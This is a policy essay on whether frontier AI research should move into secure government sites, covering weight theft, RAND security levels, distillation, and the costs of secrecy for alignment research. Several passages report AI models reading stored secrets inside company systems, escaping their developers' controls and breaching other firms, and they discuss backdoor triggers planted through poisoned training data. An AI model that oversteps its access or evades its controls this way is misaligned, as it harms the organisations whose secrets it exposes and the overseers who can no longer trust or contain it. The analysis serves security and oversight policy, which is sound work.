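Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for moving this work into secure government settings in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people, and superintelligence means AI that is much smarter than people. In the essay "IV. The Project", he predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also called such a project the only sane option.

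Aschenbrenner thought a private company probably could not withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence to steal its model weights. He also thought no chief executive should command what would amount to the country's most powerful weapon. On safety, he argued that developers might need to give up some of their lead over rivals to fix a problem with a model, and that competing companies would find it hard to agree on a pause.

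He imagined the companies merging more or less voluntarily and forming a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing firms, rather than the government simply taking them over. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would provide the money and act as a check, which it mostly could not do during the Manhattan Project because few members knew about it. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies would be free to develop civilian uses.

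In another essay in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposed that data centers have no connection to outside networks and that researchers work in rooms built for handling secrets. The researchers would need clearances, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. This would extend the two-person rule to something AI researchers do all day, so it could be far more disruptive than requiring a second signature on a disk.

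He accepted that security would slow the work, but argued that the country would be better off keeping 90 percent of its speed than letting China steal everything. The 90 percent figure is illustrative, and the comparison assumes that without such security the United States would keep no lead at all. He also admitted that the government's security record was imperfect and that he wasn't confident a government project would be competent.

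In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The specific measures it proposed, however, were multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, and top priority for their supplies. The recommendation did not settle who would own the models or where the researchers would work.

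Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consulting firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They wanted the government to start on secure data centers before anyone agreed to a national project, because the equipment can take years to obtain. One former soldier who toured a data center thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy an important part of it. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months.

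The Harrises understandably blacked out the details of such attacks and did not name most of their interviewees, so outsiders can't check their most alarming claims, including that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

### Who would run it and who would pay

Officials from dozens of agencies helped convince Harris and Harris that DOE would probably have to oversee a national project. The department has experience with supercomputers, energy, security and the control of nuclear technology. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the project day to day. The Harrises therefore wanted a partnership in which companies did the technical work, while government officials supervised in general terms and closely monitored security, the control of the AI systems, and the chain of command.

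The cost of AI development was another reason for a partnership. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of annual federal discretionary spending. The Harrises suggested that investors keep paying to make the models more capable and profit from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and AI control (work to keep AI systems from acting against their operators' wishes). The Harrises thought companies skimped on all three because investors gain little from them.

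Government funding would give alignment researchers money that didn't depend on product sales. However, the Hamre commission warned in 2002 against letting anyone other than a laboratory's director control its security budget. If investors pay for the models and the government pays for checking them, the checkers could have secure funding but little influence over the work.

Daniel Poneman's *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* made a more modest case for DOE in 2024. Poneman thought the Manhattan Project was a poor model for AI because private companies already had most of the money, talent and intellectual property. He proposed using the national laboratories instead. The wartime project had hired companies such as DuPont to do much of its work, and DOE still relies on contractors to run its laboratories. He pointed to Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing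 companies develop nuclear reactors and assigns separate teams of scientists to keep each company's plans from the others.

Poneman also wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive law on the use, deployment and export of AI, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. He did not propose extending that law's "born secret" rule to AI, a step that would have affected researchers much more.

Poneman argued that DOE and its predecessors had almost 80 years of experience in protecting nuclear secrets, and that the methods were "deeply woven" into the contractors' culture. He did joke that some 14,000 federal officials supervised DOE's 95,000 contractor employees "at least theoretically!" Still, his argument is a generous reading of the record. His paper doesn't mention the lost hard drives, although he had assisted Baker and Hamilton's review of the case, or the break-in at Y-12 by three protesters,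 which happened while he was deputy secretary of energy.

He was more open about DOE's slowness. The department had traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD had announced plans to release new AI chips every year. His plan depends less on DOE keeping up than a national project would, because AI companies would still build the models themselves.

### Would a national project provoke an attack?

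The most developed criticism of a national project comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They all took the danger of superintelligence seriously, but thought that a government project to build it would make the world less safe. Their argument runs as follows:

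1. An American project to gain permanent superiority would threaten China whether it succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, the United States could dictate terms, and if it failed, an uncontrolled AI could endanger everybody.
2. China would know about the project, because satellites could easily see a huge computing site in the desert.
3. China would therefore try to disable it. It could start with spies and hidden sabotage, then attack the site's power or cooling systems, and in the worst case use missiles.
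4. The United States could not reliably prevent this. Putting the data center underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which countries are deterred from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage their projects. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper also notes that many of the best AI researchers are Chinese nationals, so a secret project would have to exclude them or trust them.

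Harris and Harris reply that leaving the work to private companies wouldn't remove this danger. They expect that China would also steal the model and sabotage the data centers of a private company that came close to superintelligence. The two sides disagree partly about whether the existence of a very powerful AI would be enough to provoke an attack, or whether the provocation would be the government's declared aim of using it to dominate rivals.

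The original Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how China would respond. The Soviet Union responded to it with spying, not sabotage, but the two countries were allies at the time, and nobody could have disabled Los Alamos by hacking its cooling system. Neither side of the debate can know how China would behave, but a national project would probably increase the risk of sabotage somewhat, because it would make the American government's intentions harder to deny. The Harrises' own plan would increase it further, because they wanted offensive operations against China's AI projects to be part of the American project from the beginning.

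The objection is much weaker against less ambitious arrangements. A public laboratory that tested models for dangerous behavior would pose little threat to Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues don't oppose every form of government security, since they want tighter protection of model weights.

### Concentrated power

Whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to overrule everyone else, and critics of a single national project worry about giving that power to whoever leads the government. Advocates of a project share this worry. Harris and Harris wrote that the usual checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and wanted safeguards like those on launching nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use the technology alone. They also wanted officials to be able to hear from AI researchers, including whistleblowers, without going through company executives.

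Aschenbrenner answered that private control would be worse. He argued that the American military already has the means to seize power, but that laws, courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders prevent it. He added that an AI company's board has no comparable tradition.

This argument has a gap. He expected AI to have replaced most of a company's employees by then, so a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need their help. But a president with the same AI systems might not need the help of many soldiers or officials either, which would leave fewer people in a position to refuse.

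The Harrises also argued that a superintelligence under the Chinese Communist Party would be the most dangerous concentration of power. That may be true, but it compares an American project with a Chinese one. Within the United States, the alternative is several competing companies that the government can regulate. Whether that alternative is safer depends largely on whether one company gets far ahead of the others.

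### Secret tests and outside scrutiny

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is a smaller example of secret government involvement. It calls for protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). It also has officials test the hacking abilities of the most advanced AI models, with companies taking part voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step.

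The order's tests are classified. Mingyan Liu describes the process in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to its first outside users. Liu objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake in the standard or the decision.

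Liu proposes having independent experts assess the tests at federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The second opinion would come from people who also work for the government under secrecy rules, so universities and the public would still have to take the results on trust.

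The administration settled the details of the voluntary AI safety tests by early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A White House official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

DOE does not seem to play a leading role in these tests. It has helped with the narrower question of whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, which suits its expertise. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA on a program that distinguishes dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

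Some work on chemical risks has gone to a company, Scale AI. In October 2026, it published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. Scale AI published the tests through a partnership with the federal AI center CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

In September 2026 senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The next month Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that included federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Under both proposals, the government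 would check the companies' work but not take it over.

### AI at the weapons laboratories

Scientists at the weapons laboratories already use AI companies' models as research tools. On its Venado supercomputer, Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the aim is to speed up national security research. Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

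A 2025 budget law gave DOE $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to develop AI models with industry. The law calls for "self-improving" models, which, as CSIS describes them, improve through new training data rather than by redesigning themselves. An AI helps scientists design an experiment, a supercomputer simulates it, and the results are used to train the next version of the AI. The laboratories are attractive partners because they have decades of scientific data that are not on the internet, and computers that can produce more.

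These partnerships also create new risks. Much of the AI work is done on systems less protected than those holding weapons secrets. Hackers looking for a company's model might come across information related to nuclear work, and American officials might mistake the theft for an attack on the nuclear arsenal. CSIS gives no example, but officials often struggle to tell what hackers were after.

The largest program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. It combines the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and AI in one system to speed up research, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence* web page. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) put its size at $5 billion. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 of its projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear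 fuel and critical minerals.

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for classified weapons data, set up with Amazon Web Services. It was the first cloud authorized to process Secret Restricted Data across the agency. It will connect NNSA's laboratories and plants, let their engineers use the same design and simulation tools, and run the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission. Sharing files this way could reduce the need to carry disks. It could also let one careless or disloyal user reach more data than before, unless the system strictly enforces need-to-know rules.

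In all of these programs, AI companies and cloud providers supply technology to the government for its own work. None of them puts the companies' main research under government security.

### The White House accord

The government's main safety agreement with the AI companies leaves that research where it is. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" in the accord is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

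The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and board review, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

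The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
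| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. None of the officials Stan names at the meeting works for DOE, the department the Harrises and Poneman thought best suited to the job.

The companies will hire the auditors, who have no deadline. Outside audits should be more independent than the contractor self-assessments that misled NNSA about Y-12, but a company can still choose a lenient auditor. NNSA could at least reduce a contractor's fee for poor work, whereas the White House has no obvious way to penalize a company that breaks a voluntary promise.

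### Which programs include alignment research?

Most of the existing programs use AI for other science or test whether people could misuse it. Neither is alignment research. A model's skill at hacking, for example, doesn't show whether it will follow instructions faithfully or deceive its users.

| Program | Main purpose | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Venado | National security research | None announced |
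| Genesis Mission projects at Los Alamos and Sandia | Energy and materials research | None announced |
| NNSA's classified cloud | Weapons design, simulation and data analysis | None announced |
| NNSA's work with Anthropic | Spotting dangerous nuclear conversations | No, it concerns misuse |
| Tests under Executive Order 14409 | Measuring hacking ability | No, they measure what a model can do |
| White House accord | Monitoring and auditing company models | Possibly, inside the companies |

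Some classified projects may include alignment work that the government hasn't disclosed. Among the public programs, the accord comes closest to alignment research in a secure government setting, because a team that monitors model safety could well look for signs that a model is deceiving people or ignoring instructions. But the team's members would work for the company whose models they check, and the accord's published deadlines do not require them to do research or work at a secure government site.

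## Whether such a setting would protect AI secrets

A secure government site, even an imperfect one, would need to protect AI secrets enough better than AI companies do now to justify the trouble. It would probably do so for model weights, because they are huge files that guards and isolated networks can keep in one place. The case is much weaker for the ideas behind the models, which people can share in an email or a conversation.

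The comparison is lopsided because auditors, inspectors and congressional committees have searched for lapses at the weapons laboratories for decades, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to reveal.

### The AI companies' record

The best-documented theft was at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from the company's network to his personal cloud account. The documents described the chips, software and networking equipment in the supercomputers that train Google's AI models. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files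 to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He let the trade-secret counts stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

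On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Ding, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

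The case resembles Wen Ho Lee's at Los Alamos in several ways. Both men were insiders who copied files over months. In both cases the government could prove the copying but had trouble proving that the man meant to help a foreign country. Google and Los Alamos had very different security systems, but neither stopped an employee from moving files to where they did not belong.

According to CSIS, OpenAI has reported that outsiders have also breached its internal systems, looking for details of how its models were designed.

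Companies have also exposed secrets by accident. In 2026 Anthropic left details of its unreleased Mythos model in a publicly accessible database, and then exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. OpenAI briefly let some customers select unreleased models in Codex, its coding tool, and a few developers tried one before the option disappeared. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes these incidents and notes that OpenAI's mistake exposed no weights.

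None of these cases involved the theft of a leading model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice such a theft or might keep quiet about it. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that models had escaped their controls, KQED pointed out that no rule in force required companies to disclose such incidents publicly. Other developers may therefore have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

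Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying he assumed China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research. Nobody has published evidence for this.

### RAND's five security levels

AI security is usually measured on a scale from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), extended the scale to training methods and similar know-how. The last column of the table gives examples of measures from this second report.

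| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | No removable drives, an insider-threat program |
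| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, two people present for the most sensitive access |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable countries | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Cleared staff, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

The levels are cumulative, so an organization at level 4 should also meet the requirements of levels 1 to 3. Disloyal employees appear at level 3, although they may have no budget, because they already have access. An employee planted by a foreign intelligence service is a harder problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on strict compartments to limit what such a person could take.

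RAND says a level 4 system should "likely" stop most of the attacks it is meant for, but at level 5, the highest, it says only that someone could "plausibly" claim this. Nobody can test a defense against a billion-dollar espionage operation in advance. The levels for training methods rest largely on the judgment of 20 specialists who attended a workshop or sent in their views. They mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2. But those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential.

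No company has published an independent rating of itself on this scale. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said that companies' levels were not public and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A company that allowed this would fail level 2 for weights, which requires keeping them only on servers. In 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its own scale, which ran from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner, who pointed this out in *Situational Awareness*, thought DeepMind's security was perhaps the best of any AI company's.

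In the most recent assessment, which is vague, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already be taking the lower-level measures and could probably start on level 3. That would put a typical company at around level 2. In an essay for IFP, a think tank, researchers who helped write the original RAND report proposed a national effort to reach level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of level 5 requirements for AI data centers, appeared in 2026.

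The weapons laboratories would be hard to place on the scale. For decades they have had armed guards, cleared staff and isolated networks, which are measures near the top. But Los Alamos has fallen short on exit procedures, a level 2 measure, and on blocking computer ports, a level 3 measure. DOE was also slow to complete an insider-threat program, which belongs to level 3. A new AI site that copied the laboratories' buildings and not much else could have physical barriers that meet level 5 but still fall short on level 2 measures.

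### Four things to protect

An AI developer's secrets come in several forms, and each resembles a different kind of weapons secret.

| AI asset | Nearest weapons secret | How it could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The codes and data on Lee's tapes | As a very large file, or on a stolen drive |
| Training methods | The idea of the implosion bomb | In code, documents, messages or talk |
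| Evaluation results | A list of a warhead's faults | In a short report |
| Knowledge in researchers' heads | What Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall knew | With the person |

A thief who steals model weights needs only enough computers to run them, whereas a country that steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, factories and engineers to build a weapon. Aschenbrenner compared stealing weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The thief can also remove the developer's built-in safety measures. But weights lose value quickly as better models replace them, while parts of a 1980s warhead design are still secret.

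Between 2012 and 2023, better training methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A developer who steals a year's worth of these improvements could therefore do the same work with about a third of the computing power. A stolen method can also improve every later model, while stolen weights provide only one model. But the method is of little use without the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

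Even the most valuable methods may be easy to steal. Participants in the RAND workshop thought someone could give away the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The transformer's inventors published it in 2017, but a company that made a similar discovery today might want to keep it secret.

**Evaluation results** are the findings of tests on a model, such as how well it can hack or which of its safeguards fail. An attacker can use them to choose what to target. They are usually short, and many people have reason to read them, including engineers, executives, outside testers and government officials. A secure building does little to protect a report that has to be sent to readers elsewhere. Stricter limits on who receives the details of a working attack would do more, and the rest of the report would often need less protection.

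Secure storage cannot protect what a researcher remembers. Aschenbrenner wrote that a Chinese company could offer someone $100 million to bring every secret with them. A weapons designer who went to work for a foreign weapons program would be committing a serious crime, but AI researchers often change employers, and most of what they take with them is ordinary skill. RAND lists former employees as a separate risk to the secrecy of training methods.

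Some private firms seem to keep secrets like these. People in quantitative trading, where firms use mathematical models to buy and sell investments, told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy a firm's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead. This is encouraging evidence that secrets can last even when they are quick to explain, but it is anecdotal, and foreign intelligence agencies presumably care less about trading strategies than about advanced AI.

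### Twenty-three days or one conversation

The difference in size matters for security. Weights can run to terabytes (a terabyte is a million megabytes), but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access. A developer can make copying them harder by limiting how fast data can leave the network.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the only link out of the building carries 1 megabyte per second. The time to copy them out is

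2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days. At 1,000 megabytes per second it would take 33 minutes. The table shows how long other things would take through the slow link. The last two sizes are rough assumptions.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter of the size | 500 gigabytes | 6 days |
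| The contents of Lee's tapes | 800 megabytes | 13 minutes |
| 500,000 lines of source code | 20 megabytes | 20 seconds |
| A five-page description of a training method | 15 kilobytes | 0.015 seconds |

The limit would hardly have slowed Lee down, and it would not stop a researcher from explaining the five pages to a friend in person.

Even for weights, the limit has to cover every route out of the site, because a thief with ten such links could finish copying the weights in a little over two days. The site would also need to block drives and search people at the door, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. A 23-day delay helps only if someone is watching for theft, and nobody stopped Lee during the 70 days he spent copying.

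### What the laboratories' strengths would protect

The weapons laboratories are good at controlling access to buildings and keeping classified computers off the internet, and both strengths are well suited to protecting model weights. Most researchers never need to copy a full set of weights, so a site could keep them on a few isolated machines, require two people to approve any transfer, and have guards check what leaves. Lee's case shows how this could fail, but he relied on a connection between the secure and open networks that a new site need not have.

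Companies could do some of this themselves. The argument for involving the government is stronger at levels 4 and 5, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures, such as thorough vetting of staff, may be impossible without its help. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model even after a private crash program. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. That figure is a guess, and the government could help with vetting without owning the site, but private companies clearly have less experience than the government in defending against a determined foreign state.

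The laboratories' strengths are less suited to protecting training methods, because these methods are found wherever researchers work. The specialists in the RAND study worried most about spies who work through people, and about employees who reveal too much at conferences or social events. DOE's record is weakest in these areas, as its handling of foreign visitors showed.

Connected office systems are another weakness. Document-sharing programs like SharePoint, which hackers used to enter NNSA's systems in 2025, are natural places to keep plans and research notes. A government AI project would presumably keep its most important notes on an isolated network, which would be safer than the easily hacked online services that Aschenbrenner said AI companies were using in 2024. But staff could still discuss the same subjects on connected machines, as DOE's staff did.

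Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, told AI Frontiers that under level 5 only small groups working directly with the most advanced models would face the strictest rules, and the whole company would not have to be in a sealed facility. That seems right for weights, but it is harder to see how it could work for training methods, since much of the research staff needs to know them. The 2026 report says that protecting methods requires broader restrictions on daily work. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful, and guessed that only dozens of people at a company needed the key details of any one breakthrough. If he is right, compartments could protect the details without restricting everyone, but hundreds of others would probably still know the general idea.

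### Models that customers use

Unlike nuclear weapons laboratories, AI companies sell millions of people access to what they build, so they can't simply lock the model weights in a vault. According to Nevo, there is no reliable way to ensure that an AI system's internet connection can't be used to extract its secrets. Researchers have already extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it questions.

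A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models (Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to AESOP Academy (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so the individual accounts may not have looked suspicious. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were sharing information about such copying.

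Moving the research to a government site would not prevent distillation if companies kept selling the finished models. Selling them also makes it harder to limit outgoing data. A service that sends 100 million replies a day, each of 2 kilobytes, needs an average of 2.3 megabytes per second. That is more than twice the limit in the earlier example, and someone could smuggle the weights out in that traffic in about ten days. The developer would also need to protect every data center that runs the model, not just the one where it was trained.

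A secure site would therefore protect a model best before its release. That protection could still be valuable, especially if the developer used its strongest models internally for months or never released them.

### Software that changes every week

Weapons scientists can use the same simulation codes for many years, whereas AI developers build on large collections of free software that outsiders constantly update. An attacker can slip harmful code into an update, and the specialists in the RAND study thought even fairly weak attackers could do this.

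An isolated network reduces the danger but slows updates, because someone has to check each one and carry it in, perhaps on the kind of portable drive that the laboratories spent years trying to get rid of. If the checks take weeks, researchers will be tempted to bypass them.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are affiliated with Los Alamos, wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the national security agencies had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defense needs. They blamed a lack of computing equipment and slow policy and purchasing rules. Venado was already running OpenAI's models by then, so the problem was scale and speed. An AI project under the same rules might run old software with known flaws while it waited for permission to replace it.

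### A largely international staff

Most foreign scientists at the weapons laboratories do open research, but in AI, many of the people doing the most sensitive work come from abroad. AI Frontiers cites one measure by which nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. That measure is based on where researchers earned their first degrees, so it doesn't show who is a citizen today or who would qualify for a clearance.

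Security clearances are already slow, and investigators can't easily interview the former neighbors of someone who used to live in Beijing. If a government project excluded researchers whose backgrounds are hard to check, it would lose many of the best ones to companies outside the project, which would then hold valuable secrets with less protection. If it admitted them, it might have to vet them less thoroughly than others.

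Neither the checks nor a person's nationality is a dependable guide to loyalty. Hall was American, and so was Edward Snowden, who had a clearance when he took a large number of secret files from the National Security Agency and gave them to journalists in 2013. Afterwards the agency required two people to approve high-risk tasks and watched its staff for unusual behavior, according to AI Frontiers. The NSA took these steps only after a scandal, which is a reason to doubt that a new government project would get security right from the start.

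### AI systems with access

Many AI companies let their own models read code, run experiments and search internal documents, which makes the models a kind of insider. A coding assistant with access to every project might reveal a secret method to an employee who has no need to know it, without anyone intending harm. Attackers might also tamper with a model's training data so that the model leaks information when it receives a particular signal.

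In 2026 tests, OpenAI's models got into some of the company's own systems and read hundreds of stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

DOE designed its insider-threat program for people. Its counterintelligence reviews look for signs such as hidden foreign contacts, but a model has no bank account or travel history to check. A model can also read files much faster than a person can. At level 4, RAND would ban coding assistants that run on outside computers. This would prevent them from sending secrets to another company, but an assistant inside the site could still carry information between compartments unless each compartment had its own assistant.

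The weapons laboratories have little experience with this problem, although they are starting to gain some by running AI models on their own computers. Their isolated networks would make it harder for a model to reach the outside world, but would not stop it from misusing whatever access it had inside them.

### Sharing a site with nuclear weapons

Putting AI work at an existing weapons laboratory would save time, because the guards and secure buildings are already there. But officials might mistake the theft of a company's model for reconnaissance of nuclear systems. CSIS raised this risk about the existing partnerships, and this arrangement would increase it.

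Officials who might ignore commercial spying, or respond mildly, could treat spying on the laboratories as a serious provocation and retaliate more readily. CSIS notes that this prospect might deter some hackers. It might also lead them to target the laboratories' partners, such as universities and cloud companies, which hold some of the same data with weaker defenses.

The response to the SharePoint attacks of 2025 is somewhat reassuring, since there was no public sign that anyone treated the intrusion at NNSA as preparation for a nuclear attack. But officials might be less calm during a crisis with China, especially if they could not tell who the hackers were.

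A separate site with its own networks would avoid most of this risk. It would also give up the main advantage of using a weapons laboratory, since the project would have to recruit its own guards, build its own secure rooms and find experienced security staff.

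## Whether such a setting would help alignment research

A site that kept model weights safe could still be a poor place to study alignment. Its researchers would have access to the strongest models, which few people outside the companies have now. But they would also need other people to catch their mistakes and other developers to use their results, and secrecy makes both harder. In the weapons complex, secrecy also helped to hide contamination and unethical medical experiments, which is another reason for caution.

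### What researchers could gain

Outsiders usually study a company's model by sending it questions, as a customer would. This can show that a model deceives people, but it doesn't help much in explaining why. Researchers need the weights to trace a behavior inside the model, or to retrain a copy and see whether it was hiding an ability. Companies seldom share weights, partly because they fear theft. Anyone can download the weights of some weaker models, but those models may not behave like the strongest ones. University researchers could study a company's best model on isolated computers at a guarded site, without being able to take the weights away. This is the best reason to build such a site, though the benefit depends on companies agreeing to supply their newest models.

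A government institute could also pay for work that no customer wants to buy. For decades the government has paid the weapons laboratories to judge, without test explosions, whether aging warheads would still work. The law requires the laboratories' directors to report on this every year and each laboratory to have a "red team" of experts challenge the conclusions. Alignment researchers similarly must judge how a system would behave in conditions that nobody can safely test. The precedent is encouraging, but Congress had a strong military reason to keep funding the warhead work and may not see as strong a reason to fund alignment research.

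An institute with nothing to sell would not have a company's strong incentive to decide that a problem is minor when a worrying result arrives the week before a release. It could still face deadlines, as government laboratories do. After the 2004 stand-down, Los Alamos put its warhead deadlines ahead of longer-term work on the uncertainty in its predictions. Of the work that was delayed, this was probably the most like alignment research. An institute inside a national race to build superintelligence might well make the same choice.

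Researchers with clearances could also learn about threats the government keeps secret. An intelligence agency might know, for example, that a foreign service was trying to plant a hidden trigger in a model's training data, and cleared researchers could design a test for it. This would help more with sabotage and misuse than with alignment in general, because no intelligence report will reveal that a model has learned to deceive its developer because of a flaw in ordinary training.

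### What secrecy could cost

Laboratories that handle secrets review papers before releasing them. A six-month delay may not matter much for a paper on plutonium, but an AI company could replace the model a paper studied before the paper came out. An institute that required clearances would also have fewer people to choose from, because clearances take a long time to get and many AI researchers come from abroad.

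Alignment research has benefited from people in different organizations checking each other's work. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that an OpenAI model they had trained to write insecure code had begun giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In June OpenAI researchers traced the effect to patterns of activity inside the model and found that a few hundred harmless training examples could reverse it. If Betley's group had worked under need-to-know rules, the people best placed to explain the result might not have heard of it for a long time. This is only one successful case, and secret research may have had successes that outsiders don't know about.

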